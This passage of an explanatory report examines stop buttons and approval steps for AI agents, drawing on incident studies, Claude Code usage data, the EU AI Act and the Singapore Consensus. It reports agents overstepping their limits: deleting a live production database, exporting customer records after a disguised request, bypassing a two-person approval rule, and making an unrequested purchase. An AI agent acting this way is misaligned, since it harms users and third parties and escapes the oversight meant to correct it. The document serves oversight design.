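The formula counts actions, so it is less useful when one action does most of the harm. In 2026 a Cursor agent working on a routine task in a test environment deleted PocketOS's live production database and the backups stored on the same volumes. This took roughly nine seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. A user who needed 35 seconds to halt the agent would have been about 26 seconds too late. Someone watching closely might have pressed stop after six seconds, but that would have helped only if the deletion hadn't already taken effect.

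The better protections had to be in place beforehand. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing domain names but also allowed it to delete live data. A token without that permission would have prevented the deletion, and a backup under a separate account would have made the data recoverable.

### Whether anyone notices and presses

People often don't watch their agents continuously. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record of its steps hard to follow (one said, "I don't know what it's doing"), and 11 also switched to other work while they waited.

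Users often have little time to stop an agent. The median Claude Code turn, in which the agent works on one prompt, lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*, a summary of Anthropic's research. A prompt sets off about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Together, these figures suggest an action every four or five seconds, so if a user needs 35 seconds to halt the agent, it would take about eight of its ten actions first. This estimate is rough because it combines a median and an average from different samples. Many of those actions would be harmless, such as reading a file.

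People who see a problem may still not press the stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law deals with stopping machines, describes an accident on a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. A man fell and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The two accidents show how much the response to the same button can vary, though they are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

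Training doesn't solve this either. Perez cites aviation research that found pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Someone using an agent has far less training than a pilot and usually no rule about when to stop.

### Incidents in which people couldn't intervene

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how interactions between people and agents fail, using two public catalogues of AI incidents containing 3,754 records. They searched for the names of agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against news reports and other sources. They dropped 255 in which the system wasn't an agent, caused no actual failure, or caused harm that didn't arise from its interaction with people.

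They sorted the other 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could count under several. They also classed 453 of the incidents as low-autonomy and 242 as high-autonomy. Low autonomy meant that a person took part in each contribution the agent made. High autonomy meant that the agent made decisions and carried them out itself, while people delegated the work, approved proposals or observed. Two researchers separately classified a fifth of the incidents, and their agreement was good for every kind of failure and very good for autonomy.

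These three kinds of failure matter most for judging a stop control:

| Failure | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention: people can see the problem but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention: someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and doesn't regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: people can't undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

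Almost all incidents with no time to intervene are in the high-autonomy group, as the timing calculation would suggest. The PocketOS incident is one of them. In another, someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The agent didn't have to ask anyone first, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

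These counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs went well, and a user who stops an agent in time is unlikely to appear in the news. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in size between the counts. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years, so the two columns partly compare older products with newer ones.

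The 42 failed interventions are weaker evidence about stop buttons than they seem. In most of the low-autonomy cases, a system continued after the user objected, as when the Replika chatbot kept making sexual advances. That is a serious failure, but it differs from a stop signal that doesn't reach a running tool.

The 17 high-autonomy cases are more relevant. They include the OpenClaw inbox incident and one at an Australian telecommunications company, where software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software couldn't recall the technicians it had already sent.

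A stop control may give the user good oversight but leave other people unprotected, because some of the people an agent harms have no access to the control. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. That member wasn't using the agent and couldn't have known there was anything to stop.

### What interruption rates can measure

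In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The data cover interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Full automatic approval, which lets Claude act without asking, also became more common with experience, rising from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki.

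Anthropic attributes both increases to a change of strategy. New users are more likely to approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs correcting. This explanation is plausible. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four percentage points. With about four turns in a typical session, a new user would interrupt Claude about once in five sessions and an experienced user about once in three.

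An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment and found the control, but not that they acted in time or that the tools stopped. Users also interrupt Claude to give feedback, so an interruption doesn't show that anything was wrong. A count of interruptions includes both users who add a forgotten detail and users who halt a deletion.

The 91% of experienced users' turns that had no interruption are even harder to interpret, because Claude may have done good work or nobody may have been watching.

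The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to oversight. In Anthropic's June data, prompts from people with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for novices, which gave experts more to interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have had less to correct. They may also have become less careful, and the average doesn't rule that out.

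A better measure than the interruption rate would be the share of serious mistakes that users stop before the mistakes take effect. Suppose 1,000 turns contain 90 interruptions and 20 serious mistakes, and users stop 5 of the mistakes in time. The interruption rate is 9%, but users stop only 25% of the serious mistakes. To calculate that share, a company has to find the mistakes nobody noticed, either by reviewing a random sample of uninterrupted runs or by planting mistakes in test runs.

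### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must build in this ability, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that screens job applicants would generally have to comply. A general email or coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it can delete things. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't cover most of the agents discussed so far in their ordinary uses.

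It doesn't yet apply to the high-risk ones either. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The Act doesn't define "a safe state", which is a serious gap for agents. If the shop owner's agent had deleted the old name column first and been stopped before updating the code, it would have halted but left the shop unable to run. Perez compares this problem to a chemical plant, where abruptly cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak the operators wanted to prevent. Plants therefore have a planned shutdown sequence and trained people to carry it out.

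A reasonable definition of stopping for agents would require that no further action takes effect, no operation is left half finished, the logs survive, and the overseer knows about anything still unresolved. These requirements may conflict. Finishing the code update would leave the shop working, but it would also let the agent continue after someone had told it to stop. The provider should decide which requirement takes priority for each kind of task before anyone needs to use the stop button.

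The Act also does not specify who should order a halt or on what evidence. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running, and no public authority can operate the stop button.

Responsibility can move to a company that is less able to stop the system. If a recruitment firm puts its own name on another company's high-risk agent, the firm normally takes on the provider's duties, although the original company may still run the servers. The original company must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that this duty under the Act is meant for checking compliance rather than stopping the system.

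Another objection is that a legal duty to put a person in charge of a button can make a system look safer than it is. Perez cites Ben Green, who studied 41 oversight policies and concluded that they make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform. People lose attention when they monitor a process that rarely requires them to act. If something then goes wrong, the person at the button may take the blame despite having had little control. This is a danger for agent users, whom some companies already hold responsible for whatever the agent does.

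### How little other law covers

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Some aren't in force yet. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running AI system. The others mostly target a service or someone's right to use it. California's law, for example, requires a provider to withdraw a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

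Korea's rule is unusual because the trigger doesn't depend on the company's judgment. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law doesn't specify which agency should act. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system when a serious incident occurs, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

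Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two AI models, Claude and Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents. No stop occurred in 972 (80%) of the remaining 1,213. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, platforms, regulators and courts.

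The 80% figure isn't a failure rate for stop buttons, because the incident database collects things that went wrong and may omit stops that prevented harm. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop, so if a user pressed stop just after an agent had finished deleting a database, the incident would still count as having no stop.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez classified 506 of those as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking technology. For agentic systems the pattern reversed, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. This suggests that a new legal power to halt agents wouldn't help much unless companies also built the technology to stop them.

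The evidence for agents is thin, though. Only 6 of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez changed 5 of 24 classifications that both models had agreed on, in a sample deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Wang and colleagues used the same database as this study for one of their two catalogues, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

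Perez found that someone stopped 32% of the incidents involving agentic systems, compared with 18% of those involving non-agentic ones. Wang and colleagues found that incidents with no time to intervene were concentrated at high autonomy. These findings can both be true despite their apparent disagreement about autonomy, because a company or regulator can halt a fleet of robots after one accident even if nobody had time to prevent that accident.

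### Who else can stop an agent

Often the user isn't the only one who can stop an agent. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access until July 1. A provider's stop like this affects every user at once, including those whose agents are working well, while a user's stop normally affects one run.

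A provider's stop may be less effective at stopping any particular run, because tool calls already under way can continue after the model stops answering. It also leaves users without a record of what their agents left unfinished. Providers need to be able to stop agents when a danger affects many people, but this is a poor substitute for a user's own control.

A stop control also needs a rule about who may use it. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. In an office, a colleague who sees an agent sending wrong emails may also be unable to stop it. But allowing anyone to stop an agent is also risky. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

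For most agents, a good compromise would be to let anyone affected pause new actions, but require proof of the owner's identity for anything that deletes data or changes permissions. A mistaken pause usually delays work by a few minutes, though in hospitals or factories the pause itself might cause harm.

### Reversal as part of stopping

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets a higher standard than the EU's stop-button rule. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers and people from AI companies and government institutes. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define *interruptibility* as people's ability to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point". The agent must also be unable to tamper with these controls.

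Including reversal makes sense, because a user who stops an agent after 70 deletions still has 70 missing files. Bengio and colleagues assign reversing the effects to whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. The EU act also requires overseers to be able to reverse something, but that is the system's "output". It is clear what this means for a recommendation to reject a job applicant, but less clear when an agent has already emailed the rejection.

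No agent that sends emails can literally meet the Singapore definition, since nobody can reverse a message that someone has read. The definition is more useful as a test of what an agent may do on its own. If people can't reverse an action, a stop control can't make it fully interruptible, and the product needs some protection before the action happens.

The companion report also describes controls between full speed and a complete halt. In IBM's *containment ladder*, the system first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. Limiting tool use reduces r in the timing formula, which gives the user more time to notice a problem before much has happened. This limit would not have helped PocketOS if a single request was enough to delete the database.

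This is guidance, not law, and many of its examples come from companies describing their own practices. It shows what experts and developers think a good control should do, but it is much weaker evidence that existing products do it.

### Intervening when needed or approving in advance

There are two main views of what oversight requires. The first requires only that people can intervene when they need to. Anthropic leans towards this view. In its February study, it called on policymakers to focus on enabling intervention "rather than imposing rigid controls", according to ypyl's *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026). The second requires a person to approve any irreversible action before the agent takes it. Singapore's framework for agents recommends this approval for irreversible and high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour, and any limits the user has set.

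The best argument for relying on intervention is that people stop reading approval requests when there are too many of them. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this *approval fatigue* as a central weakness. A user who clicks Allow a hundred times an hour provides little oversight and may be less alert when a dangerous request arrives. Experienced Claude Code users seem to prefer watching and interrupting, but that doesn't show that this approach is safer.

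The argument for requiring approval is that some harm happens faster than anyone can respond. Even someone watching closely could not reliably have saved the PocketOS database, but a pause before the deletion would have given them as long as they needed to refuse. In another case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A stop button was of little use because the journalist didn't know the agent was about to buy anything.

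Approval steps can also fail. Wang and colleagues describe agents that skipped the approval step, had no such step for the action that mattered, or inherited the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An agent can also act on a parallel branch while an approval request is waiting. And the software may not detect that an action is dangerous, for example when a token for managing domain names can also delete a database.

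Requiring approval before irreversible actions is still the better rule, because the objections mostly apply to badly designed approval steps or to asking for approval of every action. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, three of them irreversible, and each request takes 15 seconds to read carefully. Approving all 100 would take 25 minutes, but approving only the irreversible ones would take 45 seconds. Intervention is enough for the other 97 if the user can undo them after a late stop.

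| Action | Is a stop control enough? | What else the product needs |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files that have a checkpoint | Usually, because the user can undo the edits after a late stop | A list of changes and a way to restore them |
| Moving emails to the trash | Usually, if the user notices before the trash is emptied | A pause after a set number of emails |
| Emailing customers | No, because each email is final once sent | Approval of the text and recipients, or a delay before sending |
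| Paying someone | No, because a refund may depend on the recipient | Approval that shows the amount and the recipient |
| Deleting a live database | No, because the deletion can finish in seconds | No permission by default, separate backups, and approval by someone who can check the request |

Approving a batch can work as well as approving each action if the user can see the whole batch. Someone sending the same email to ten customers can check the message and the list of names. With 500 different messages, they would probably check a few and trust the rest, so it would be safer for the agent to send the first 20 and then pause.

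A product team should also test whether people read the agent's approval requests. It can plant a few wrong ones in trial runs, such as a payment with an extra zero, and count how many people approve them. If most people approve them, the team should first try showing the amount more clearly or asking less often. If that doesn't help, a spending limit that the agent can't override would protect users better than another prompt.
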